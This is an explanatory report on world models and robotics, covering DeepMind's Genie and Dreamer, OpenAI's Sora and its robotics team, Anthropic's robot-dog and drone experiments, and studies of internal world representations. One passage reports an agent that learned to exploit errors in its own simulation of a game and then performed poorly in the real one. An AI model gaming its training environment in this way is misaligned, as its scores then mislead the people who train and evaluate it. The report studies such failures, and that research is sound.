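| Genie 1, early 2024 | Controls inferred from video | 160 × 90 pixels, about 1 frame per second | Memory of 16 frames | Unrealistic results |
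| Genie 2, December 2024 | 3D worlds with keyboard control | 360p, slower than real time | Up to 60 seconds in theory | Forgot things that left the view |
| Genie 3, August 2025 | Real-time play, events added by text | 720p, 24 frames per second | Several minutes | Errors on longer runs, illegible text |
| Genie 4, October 2026 | Sound, speech, planning by Gemini | Photorealistic scenes in real time | Around a minute | Objects and details drift |

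*Game Worlds on Tap* explains that Genie 2 used an encoder to turn frames into latent representations, a transformer to predict the next representation from the previous ones and the player's key presses, and a decoder to turn that prediction back into a picture. Reports of its limits vary because they measure different things. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* gives 60 seconds as the theoretical maximum but notes that the pictures often went wrong much earlier. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* puts the limit at 20 seconds, and TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) reports that Genie 2 retained what was out of view for only about 10 seconds.

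In Genie 3, a user could type an instruction mid-session to change the weather or introduce an object. This is useful for training because a developer can simulate a child running into the road without endangering a real one. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, built its own world model on Genie 3 in February 2026 to simulate driving, according to Wikiwand's *Genie (world model)*.

One minute at 24 frames per second is 1,440 frames. By the formula LeCun uses against LLMs, a model that could never recover from a mistake would need an error rate below about 0.05% per frame to have an even chance of generating that minute without one. Some mistakes, such as a wrong shadow, do correct themselves, but a vanished chair usually won't come back in the same place.

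Genie 4's limit is around a minute, down from the several minutes DeepMind reported for Genie 3. Users lost little, because Google had already restricted the public version of Genie 3 to 60 seconds per world. Sound and photorealism probably also increase the computing power needed to generate each second. More strikingly, the list of weaknesses has hardly changed. In 2025 DeepMind warned that Genie 3 struggled with several agents acting together, real places, legible text and long sessions. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists all four again.

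### What Gemini does inside Genie 4

DeepMind's Genie 4, released on October 27, 2026, divides the work between a fast model and slower ones. Genie has to generate a world while someone moves through it, which leaves about 42 milliseconds per frame at Genie 3's frame rate. A language model that reasoned for two seconds would delay 48 frames. So Gemini models work in the background, interpreting the user's instructions and planning what should happen, while Genie keeps generating frames. gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026) relates this to agent designs that predate LLMs. Another model in the Gemini family, Gemini Omni, keeps the simulation's appearance and behaviour close to the real world.

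If a user types "the robot knocks the cup off the table and the cat runs away", Gemini could break this into a sequence in which the arm touches the cup, the cup slides and falls, it smashes, and the noise startles the cat. Genie would then only have to draw each event. A written plan is better at preserving facts that fit in words, such as that the cup is now broken, than the exact position of every piece on the floor. DeepMind acknowledges that visual details and objects still drift, especially after several complicated instructions.

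The laboratory also tried the combination in robotics. Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, wrote a detailed multi-step plan for a robot task. The system passed these steps to Genie 4 as text captions while Genie rendered a simulated robot carrying them out. Google DeepMind presented this as an early exploration and gave no success rates, although it described the result as "an infinite playground for robotics simulations".

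That description is premature, because the captions may specify the outcome of an action. TechRepublic reports that when DeepMind tested an agent in Genie 3, Genie had no information about the agent's goal and simulated only the consequences of its actions. A bad decision could therefore lead to a bad result. In the Genie 4 experiment, a caption might read "the gripper lifts the cup". A generator trained to follow captions would probably show a successful lift, even if the real cup would have slipped. One of DeepMind's demonstration prompts for Genie 4 asks for a laboratory robot whose drops of liquid set off tiny electric sparks. A robot that practised in that simulation would learn incorrect chemistry.

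A more useful version would give Genie the robot's motor commands, or at least a description of the attempted movement without its result. Gemini could then use the outcome Genie generates to revise its plan.

### Spelling "Argon" in a video

DeepMind came closer to such a loop two weeks before Genie 4's release. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes an experiment in which Argon directed a pair of robot hands inside a video that Gemini Omni was generating. The hands had to spell ARGON with five Scrabble tiles scattered on a table. Argon wrote a short instruction with a time for each movement, looked at frames from the resulting video, and then wrote the next instruction, finishing in 33 steps.

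The engineers worked around Omni's weaknesses by instructing Argon to ask for one simple movement at a time, keep idle hands out of the camera's view, and state which parts of the table became empty after a tile moved. An ordinary physics simulator tracks those empty spaces automatically, but with Omni, the language model had to supply some of the object permanence that the world model lacked.

Argon was also learning to control the video, which is different from learning to control a robot. If Omni's video didn't follow an instruction, Argon could reword the instruction until the tiles ended up in the right places, but rewording wouldn't improve a real robot's grip. The experiment shows that an LLM can detect and correct mistakes in a simulation. To help a robot, engineers would still have to translate the successful movements into motor commands and test them on real tiles.

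When physical accuracy mattered most, DeepMind used older technology. In another demonstration, Argon controlled Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and had it step on the pedal of a rubbish bin and drop a can inside. Because standing on three legs is easy to get wrong, Argon first practised with a copy of the bin that it built in MuJoCo, a conventional physics engine. MuJoCo's worlds look less realistic than Genie's, but MuJoCo calculates forces from equations, while Genie's worlds contain no explicit forces.

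DeepMind began connecting Gemini to robots in March 2025 with Gemini Robotics, a vision-language-action model made by further training Gemini 2.0 on robot data. Gemini Robotics 1.5, released that September, used one model to reason about a task and another to move the robot. Argon can also control an arm through a small set of commands such as "grasp" and "place", without extra training for the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has controlled robots too. Rao reports that Argon beat every other frontier model on ERQA, DeepMind's own set of questions about physical and spatial problems, with a score of 87%. That score seems to weaken Li's complaint in late 2025 that such models rarely beat chance at judging distance and orientation, although ERQA tests a different mixture of skills.

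### Do skills from generated worlds carry over?

DeepMind's case for Genie depends on whether an agent that practises in generated worlds also improves outside them. The clearest evidence so far comes from DeepMind's Dreamer 4, which learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play and never practised in the game itself.

The skills did transfer. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, a late step on the way to diamonds, in 29% of attempts. This was nearly three times the rate of an agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model for text and images, that imitated the same recordings. Here, practice in a world model helped more than a language model's general knowledge. But Dreamer 4 reached diamonds in only 0.7% of attempts, and the test used the same game as the recordings. With 100 hours of labelled actions, the world model followed a player's controls nearly as well as it did with all 2,500 hours.

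SIMA 2, released in November 2025, works in many more worlds. This agent, built on Gemini, sees a game's screen, follows spoken or written instructions and operates the keyboard and mouse. It roughly doubled the success rate of the first SIMA and also did better in games it had never played. DeepMind then put it into new worlds made by Genie 3, where it could find its way around and carry out instructions.

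This mostly shows transfer in the opposite direction, from human-made games to generated worlds. DeepMind also let SIMA 2 improve by practising without human examples. Gemini set it tasks and scored its attempts, and later versions of the agent trained on that experience and succeeded at tasks that earlier ones had failed. DeepMind reported doing this in Genie's worlds as well. The method saves a great deal of human work, but it depends on Gemini scoring the attempts correctly. If Gemini mistakes a cup that is about to fall for one that is standing safely, SIMA 2 will learn to leave cups in that position. Improvement inside Genie's worlds also doesn't show that the agent would do better in a real kitchen. Genie 4's page lists training agents like SIMA among its future applications.

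DeepMind has better evidence that world models can help test real robots than that they can help train them. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video generator to simulate eight versions of a robot's control model, and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. The simulator could predict which versions would do better. That could save many hours of laboratory work. But a simulator can rank versions correctly even if it misjudges how often each one succeeds, and a robot that learns from those misjudgements will repeat them.

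### Does a convincing world show understanding?

Google calls Genie 4 a "key stepping stone" to AGI. TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* objects that making convincing fake worlds does not mean AI understands the real one. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of someone who walks round a generated castle and comes back to find a tower where there had been only sky. It asks whether the system maintains a reliable world or mainly predicts how one should look next.

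Genie's developers can fairly reply that predicting how a world should look requires some knowledge of how it works. If a player walks into a ball, Genie has to make it roll without the help of a game engine, as a researcher explains in Google's *Ask a Techspert*. A model that had only memorised how things look could not respond sensibly to thousands of different players. The developers also don't claim to have finished. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, members of the Genie team compare world models in 2026 to language models the year before ChatGPT.

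But people are poor judges of whether a simulated result is correct. For example, the cup whose centre is 6 cm from the edge of the table should stay standing after a push of 5.5 cm and tip over after a push of 6.5 cm. A video of either push would look convincing with either ending, because a viewer cannot see a difference of 5 mm. To find out whether the model has the physics right, a researcher would have to simulate many pushes and check that the result changes at 6 cm. Tests of physics in video models make similar checks for falling, colliding and flowing objects.

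Agents are also good at finding the mistakes in a simulation. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside its own simulation of the fireball game, and it learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. With the simulation at its most predictable setting, the agent survived for 2,086 time steps there but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers made the simulation more random, and therefore harder, the agent's score there dropped to 918, but its score in the real game rose to 1,092.

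A world model can be useful for training without being accurate in every detail, but even one that looks perfect can be useless if it makes the wrong kind of mistakes. If the cups in a generated kitchen sometimes fall after a push of 5 cm and sometimes after 7 cm, an agent will learn to leave a margin. If they always survive a 7 cm push that would make real cups fall, the agent will learn to push too far and will break real cups.

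## Why do OpenAI and Anthropic rely on general-purpose models?

OpenAI and Anthropic expect the models that write software and use computers to eventually operate robots too, so neither now treats the physical world as needing a separate kind of model. OpenAI came to this view late. It presented its video generator, Sora, as a step towards simulating the physical world, and at the start of 2026 its researchers still expected to base their robotics work on similar models. It abandoned Sora in March, and in November it confirmed that it had broken up its separate robotics team. Anthropic, which makes no video generator, has tested how well its model Claude can operate a commercially available robot dog and drone.

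### Why OpenAI left robotics in 2020

OpenAI was training robots years before ChatGPT. In 2018 it taught a robotic hand called Dactyl to turn a block, and in 2019 the hand worked a Rubik's cube, as 宋 (2026) recounts in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*. An ordinary algorithm chose the moves, and the hand carried them out. OpenAI trained the controller in simulation and kept changing the simulated friction, weights and other conditions, so that conditions on the real hand would be one more variation. The hand made mistakes, but it kept going when researchers tied some of its fingers together or prodded it with a toy giraffe.

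OpenAI stopped its robotics research in 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founders, later blamed a shortage of data. Robots break and gather experience slowly, and skills learned with one robot hand may not transfer to another, whereas the internet already held an enormous amount of text. So OpenAI's original reason for concentrating on language was practical. It had not shown that a machine could learn about the physical world from text, and it soon tried to return to robotics. It invested in the robot makers 1X and Figure, and set up a new robotics team in 2024. Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025 to develop its own models.

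OpenAI then began collecting its own data. By January 2026 about 100 people were working in three shifts at a laboratory in San Francisco to record robot movements, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). The company also had a model trained on video, which is far easier to get than robot data.

### How Sora worked

In *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI argued that scaling up video generators was a promising way to build general simulators of the physical world. The report introduced Sora, which could generate up to a minute of video from a written description.

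A minute of 1080p video at 24 frames per second contains about 9 billion colour values (1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 3 colours × 1,440 frames), too many for a transformer to process one by one. Sora therefore worked on a compressed version:

1. A compression network turned the video into a smaller latent representation, shrinking it in both space and time.
2. The system cut this representation into "spacetime patches". Each one covered a small area of the picture for a short time, and did the job that a token does in an LLM.
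3. In training, the developers added random noise to the patches, and a transformer had to recover the clean ones with the help of a caption.
4. To make a new video, Sora started from patches of pure noise, cleaned them up and passed the result to a decoder, which turned it back into pixels.

In its simplest form, the penalty in training is

loss = ‖clean patches − guess(noisy patches, caption)‖²

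When noise hides most of a falling cup, the network will guess better if it has learned how cups fall, so there is reason to hope that such training teaches physics. But the network can also guess well by recalling similar videos, and the loss does not show which method it used.

This kind of network, the diffusion transformer, came from a 2023 paper by Bill Peebles, who later led Sora, and Saining Xie, now at LeCun's AMI Labs. Sora also depended on language models. OpenAI trained a captioning model to describe every training video in detail, and used GPT to expand users' short requests.

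### What OpenAI said came from scale

OpenAI reported several abilities that it had not designed into Sora and called them "purely phenomena of scale". When the camera moved, people and objects kept their places in three-dimensional space. Objects that were hidden or left the picture were often, though not always, still there when the view returned to them. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man who bit into a burger left a bite mark. If the prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora generated the game's world and controlled the player.

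OpenAI's evidence was a set of selected videos. It compared clips made at different points in training and found that quality improved markedly with more computing power, but it gave no error rates and left out the details of the model. The report contained no scaling law for physics like those Kaplan's group had found for text. OpenAI also admitted that Sora got basic events wrong, such as glass shattering, and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

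Sora was also less useful to a robot as a world model because it took text, pictures and video as input, but not the robot's movements. Someone could ask for a video of a robot pushing a cup, but couldn't directly enter pushes of 4 cm and 7 cm to compare the results. Even in the Minecraft example, Sora generated the player's actions itself. DeepMind's first Genie, from about the same time, let a person choose each action.

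OpenAI made a stronger claim when it released Sora 2 in September 2025. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), it wrote that systems with advanced world simulation "will be critical for training AI models that deeply understand the physical world". It compared the first Sora to GPT-1 and suggested that Sora 2 might be equivalent to GPT-3.5, the generation of language models behind the original ChatGPT.

OpenAI's best argument was that a useful simulator must be able to model failure as well as success. This matters a great deal for robots. If a basketball player missed a shot in an earlier model's video, the ball might jump to the hoop anyway because the prompt had asked for a basket. In Sora 2, the ball bounced off the backboard. DeepMind's later experiment with Genie 4 and a captioned robot could have had the same problem as the earlier models.

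However, OpenAI built a social network on Sora 2, where people could put themselves and their friends into generated clips. This used a lot of computing power and had little to do with teaching robots to handle objects. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the team presented the network as an early step towards a future in which copies of people would live inside Sora, do tasks there and report back.

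### The end of Sora and the robotics team

Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that OpenAI abandoned Sora in March 2026 because it used too much computing power. Users lost access on April 26. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of broader cuts to "side projects" that needed many servers. In the same month, according to 宋, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff to focus on the core business. The company wanted to put its resources into ChatGPT and compete with Anthropic for programmers and business customers.

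The research behind Sora continued for a while under another name. On May 31 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invited applications to OpenAI Robotics. He wrote that the team had grown over the past year out of world-simulation research led by Aditya Ramesh, one of Sora's developers. OpenAI had had a robotics team since 2024, so Ramesh's group had presumably joined it or taken it over. Altman said the team would first make robots to help skilled workers build infrastructure, and that he eventually wanted everyone to have a personal robot. In September the company was still hiring many robotics staff, with base salaries of up to $500,000.

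Meanwhile, Peebles had left and founded a start-up with the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. The company planned to train its own video models for film-makers, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. In October OpenAI was negotiating to let the start-up adapt and sell Sora in return for shares, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the numbers it would need to run and retrain Sora independently. OpenAI would hardly have discussed handing them over if it still saw Sora as the foundation of its robots.

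Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, broke the news of the reorganisation on November 13. The robotics researchers had moved to OpenAI's main research group under Mark Chen, and the hardware and applications staff to the Applied division under OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI had booked a stand at a robotics conference in Austin that week, but Shao found it empty. The company said it was trying to speed up its work on robots, and it still planned to show a humanoid robot in 2027. According to 钟 (2026), in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*, David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer who had worked on the first Sora, responded to the news by saying that robotics research was continuing and that 15 posts were open. OpenAI had more than 800 vacancies altogether.

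### A technical reason and a financial one

OpenAI gave Shao a technical explanation. At the start of 2026, its researchers assumed that the best way to make progress in robotics was to build on models such as Sora, which needed some implicit understanding of the physical world to produce realistic videos. Since then, a spokesperson said, GPT-6 Astra and other general-purpose models had proved able to control robots directly. According to 宋, the original plan was for a video model to learn a sense of physics, which engineers would then distil by training a second network to reproduce what the first had learned in a form that could control a robot. A general-purpose model made the intermediate step unnecessary.

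A test by Nvidia researchers supports this account. An agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 74.8% of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 51% for the best specialised model. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably now sees robotics as "no longer a special problem".

But this cannot be why OpenAI closed Sora, because Astra came out in early September, more than five months after the decision. Until that summer, general-purpose models were much better at assisting specialised robot models than at controlling robots themselves, according to 虎嗅's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). OpenAI reportedly closed Sora because of its use of computing power. The closure may even have helped end the Sora-based plan for robots, since OpenAI stopped running the product and lost the person who had led it.

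The financial and technical reasons for breaking up the robotics team are harder to separate. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Yet moving people to other teams saves little on salaries. Even if the company had dismissed all 100 data collectors and each had cost it $100,000 a year, the annual saving would have been less than 0.1% of that quarterly loss. Training a separate robot model could cost far more, so a general-purpose model that can do the same job saves money as well as being technically attractive.

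In that case the two reasons support each other, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one counted.

The reversal is weak evidence about which kind of model is better for robots. In its explanation, OpenAI does not compare a robot controlled by a Sora-based model with one controlled by Astra, so the video route may have lost because Astra became good enough sooner. The reversal also supports only part of LeCun's view. He has long said that generating pixels is a wasteful way to teach a machine about the world, and OpenAI dropped its pixel generator because it used too much computing power. But OpenAI replaced it with a descendant of the language models that he calls a dead end.

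### Amodei's view of robots

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", his preferred term, would probably resemble today's LLMs in form, although it might have a different architecture. It would have no body, but it could control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer. On this view, a robot is one more device for a model that can already use a computer.

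Anthropic's researchers have taken the same approach in their experiments. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* lists operating hardware among the many human abilities they expect AI models to acquire. The company has also introduced a standard, MHS, for connecting AI models to scientific and manufacturing equipment, according to Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (2026). The reports on Project Pilot and the earlier Project Fetch don't respond to LeCun's objections or explain why Anthropic makes no video generator. Cost is a plausible reason, given what happened to Sora, but that is a guess.

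### Project Fetch

For Project Fetch, an experiment in August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and gave each team a robot dog. Only one team could use Claude. Both teams had to connect a laptop to the dog, read its camera and its lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), write a program to steer it, and finally make it find a beach ball and bring it back on its own. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports the results.

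The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the dog, because online instructions were confusing and sometimes wrong. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method after reading incorrect advice, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. But the team without Claude wrote its steering program faster. The team with Claude produced about nine times as much code, some of it for ideas that didn't help.

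Both the people and their programs made mistakes that a better grasp of the surroundings would have prevented. The team with Claude told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab it. The same team trained its program to recognise a green ball, then put the ball on green artificial grass, where the dog had trouble finding it.

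Claude Opus 4.1, the model they used, could not do the tasks alone. It got stuck connecting to the dog. Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
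|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Time for five tasks | Did not finish them all | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7's times are averages over three trials. With only two human teams, the exact ratios are unreliable, but a gap of 19 to 38 times is too large to be explained by one slow team. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics, and they attribute the gains to much more general scaling. This is the strongest support in these experiments for relying on general-purpose models.

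The tasks suited an LLM, though. Connecting to a sensor is mostly a matter of reading documentation and writing code, and Claude didn't have to work out how to move the dog's legs. The final task, bringing the ball back, also required seeing how each push moved the ball and adjusting the next one. Opus 4.7 could get the dog behind the ball but could not control the ball well enough to return it.

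LeCun would recognise this weakness, since he thinks a world model should judge a push before the system makes it. But the two human teams also failed to write a program that could fetch the ball, even though people have some understanding of how balls roll. A researcher with more experience of robots later succeeded. So the failure may have come from a lack of expertise or time, and Ilie and colleagues expect current Claude models to succeed with more time and supporting software.

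### Project Pilot

In a later experiment, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, on a more useful and more worrying task. A model had to fly a small drone through an office, find a particular person and follow them. Andon Labs split this into five parts, with the model writing software to turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a map of obstacles, locate the drone on that map, fly between rooms, recognise the person from a photograph, and keep them in view.

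The resulting test, Drone-Bench, runs the five parts in simulation. Andon's staff used coding agents to help write a baseline solution to each part, and showed that the solutions worked together on a real drone. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Claude Fable 5 did best. In ten simulations of each part, it matched or beat Andon's solution at least once on four of the five parts, and its average result did so on three. Its average results were about as good as the best single results that earlier models had achieved six months before. These scores are from the middle of 2026, and newer models have come out since.

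The exception was the first part, reconstructing the office, where the best score was only about 47% of the standard. On the real drone, Fable 5 followed a person more closely than Andon's own program did, but errors in its map caused further errors in locating itself and choosing a route, which ruined the whole flight. It misidentified a wall as a doorway and flew the drone into it.

Turning videos of a room into accurate geometry is what Fei-Fei Li means by spatial intelligence, and a separate spatial model such as Atlas specialises in it. Project Pilot therefore supports her claim that language models are weak in this area, but it gives less support to the idea that they need replacing. Algorithms for reconstructing rooms already exist, and Andon's staff adapted one with help from coding agents. A Claude model that learned to do the same, or to use Atlas when it needed a map, would pass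 the test without becoming a different kind of system.

Fable 5 also showed some skill at working out geometry through code. To estimate the tilt of the drone's camera, it found the grout lines between floor tiles in a video and calculated where they would meet in the distance. Its answer was within four degrees of the true angle. For flying a drone, getting the angle right matters more than having a feeling for space, which this method doesn't require.

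The test was easy in other ways, because the drone flew slowly in one office with few people around. Anthropic says judging how well models could do this in practice would require harder and more varied tests.

### Code first, robots later

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". 虎嗅 reported that when Astra came out in September 2026, Brockman said the world had entered the age of AGI, and that OpenAI's marketing for the model emphasised self-improvement. Many roboticists were more excited by how well Astra could control a robot arm.

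One reason to start with code is that models can practice it faster than physical tasks. Suppose that testing a program takes one second, and that a robot needs a minute to attempt a task and put everything back. In a day, one computer could run 86,400 tests, while one robot could make 1,440 attempts. A company can also add computers without having to build practice kitchens or replace broken cups, as it would for robots. If models learn from attempts that a machine can check, they will improve at programming long before they improve at housework.

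Skill at programming may then carry over to robots. Ilie and colleagues compare Claude's use of the robot dog with how earlier models learned to use existing software tools before writing their own. They think models could likewise start by operating robots that people designed and later write the controllers themselves, although there may be substantial barriers.

Automated AI research is the most ambitious version of this plan. A model that can do the work of AI researchers could, in principle, build any system still needed to understand the physical world. Anthropic already tests Claude's ability to contribute to AI research by having it train a network that could control a four-legged robot. In 2025 Claude could not yet do this without help.

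Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, has pointed out that companies whose robots work in factories gather data about those places that general datasets can't reproduce (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). Better programming does not remove this obstacle, because an automated researcher might write a new training program in an hour but would still have to wait for the robots to handle the parts. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was unclear how much the need for physical trial and error would slow progress.

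O'Shei adds that a robot relying on a large model in a distant data centre has to wait for each reply and may lose its connection. 虎嗅 also lists high running costs and poor precision among Astra's weaknesses. Cheaper and faster models would reduce some of these problems. 宋 interviewed people in the robotics industry, who thought GPT could help but was still far from replacing specialised models.

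OpenAI is building a humanoid and Anthropic keeps testing robots, so neither company ignores the physical world. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers and their co-authors, tested language models on several kinds of body, including a robot arm and a simulated humanoid, with controls that ranged from single motor commands to high-level instructions. The more serious criticism is that both companies may overestimate how much of a model's ability will carry over from text to a body.

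Evidence for that came in December 2026, when *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first through written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. With the robot, they often failed to understand what was around them and behaved much worse as a result. The situations were designed to bring out failures, so the results don't show how often such mistakes would happen in normal use. But the models were the same in both versions, and the written descriptions gave them much of the information that they had to perceive for themselves when controlling the robot.

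## Do language models and video generators learn how the world works?

A network that predicts the next token or frame may build an internal model of whatever produced the data, or it may rely on shortcuts. If it reliably builds such a model, AI companies have less reason to develop a separate one. Researchers have mostly tested this on small worlds whose right answers they know, such as board games, street maps and orbits. The networks often do represent the state of their world, but those representations can become inaccurate in unfamiliar situations, and a network can predict well without learning the laws that govern its world.

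### A board inside a language model

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of the moves therefore doesn't directly show which colour is on each square. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the game from lists of moves, without seeing the rules or a board. It has 25 million parameters and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines the original model and reports that it predicts a legal next move in 99.94% of positions.

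To find out whether Othello-GPT keeps track of the board, the researchers trained probes, which are small separate programs that try to read something from the numbers inside a network, in this case whether each square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only multiply the numbers by constants and add them up, were right 76–79% of the time. More powerful probes were right 88–98% of the time. But *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that a powerful probe might be working out the board from traces of the moves rather than finding it already represented in the network.

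The researchers therefore also changed the network's internal numbers so that one disc appeared to have the other colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is much stronger evidence than the probes gave, because it shows that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

The linear probes had done badly because they were trained to detect each disc's colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that Othello-GPT instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This is efficient because the same rules then work for both players. Linear probes trained on this distinction could read the board from the network's activations, and adding a vector to those activations was enough to change the internal board.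 *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with a range of language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and also found evidence of an internal board.

The board these models learn isn't perfect, though. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Othello models were trained further to output the whole board, their boards often had some squares wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The models had apparently kept what they needed for predicting moves and neglected the rest. Even so, learning to predict moves had taught them something more general. A transformer trained to judge which colour had more discs was right 96% of the time if it had already learned to predict moves and 75% if it had not.

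Othello is also an unusually easy world to reconstruct, because the moves completely determine the board, whereas a written description of a kitchen leaves out most of what is in it. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) adds that in small or very regular worlds, a larger model may do well by memorising the problem instead of tracking the state.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something similar in an ordinary language model. In 2023 they gave Meta's Llama 2 the names of places and found that a linear probe could recover the places' approximate latitude and longitude. They did the same with dates for historical figures and events. The model had therefore learned from text alone roughly where places are. But a map of cities doesn't change when someone acts, so it is no evidence that a model can predict how an action will affect an object such as a cup.

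### A taxi that loses its place

A model can make legal moves without tracking the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

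For a harder test, researchers trained transformers on taxi journeys through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each journey gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-east". The models learned to give legal directions nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route.

A model with the right map should allow the same onward journeys after two routes that end at the same intersection, and different ones after routes that end at different intersections. The taxi models did badly on tests of these rules. The map the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning also broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours.

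Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside one of these models and found an accurate map. They studied the model that gave the most accurate directions, which had learned from random walks through the city. They could read the taxi's position from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy for almost every intersection. To test whether the model also represented the streets between intersections, they inserted the representation of one intersection, gave the model a direction, and measured which other intersections' representations grew the most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%.

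The model also represented the direction of the destination. When the researchers disabled this representation, the model still gave legal directions but could rarely reach distant destinations, so its knowledge of the streets was separate from its ability to tell which way to go.

The errors arose because the model fits thousands of intersections into a small space, so their representations overlap. The signal for the taxi's true position gets weaker on a long journey when the destination is still far away, which was very rare in training. Another intersection's signal can then override it, and the model gives a direction that would be legal there but not where the taxi is. In the detour test, where the researchers forced the least likely legal turn three-quarters of the time, the model made an illegal move on 26% of rides. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented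 many of these errors.

Beckmann and colleagues therefore disproved the claim that this model had no coherent map, though models trained on shortest routes may have worse ones. The practical problem that Vafa and colleagues identified remains, because losing track of the current position on a good map can lead to wrong directions, just as a bad map can. Separate world models can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. LeWorldModel, the small JEPA described earlier, usually failed to push a block into position when the background changed colour.

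### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to falling apples and rockets. In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits would learn the law.

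Researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further on examples of the force on a planet. It predicted other forces poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions was different for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these formulas was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. A simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave predictions that matched Newton's law of gravity in all five samples.

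The researchers also gave three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a list of a planet's positions, with the size of the force given for a few of them. The models estimated most of the missing values badly. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the values were forces, the test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current LLMs.

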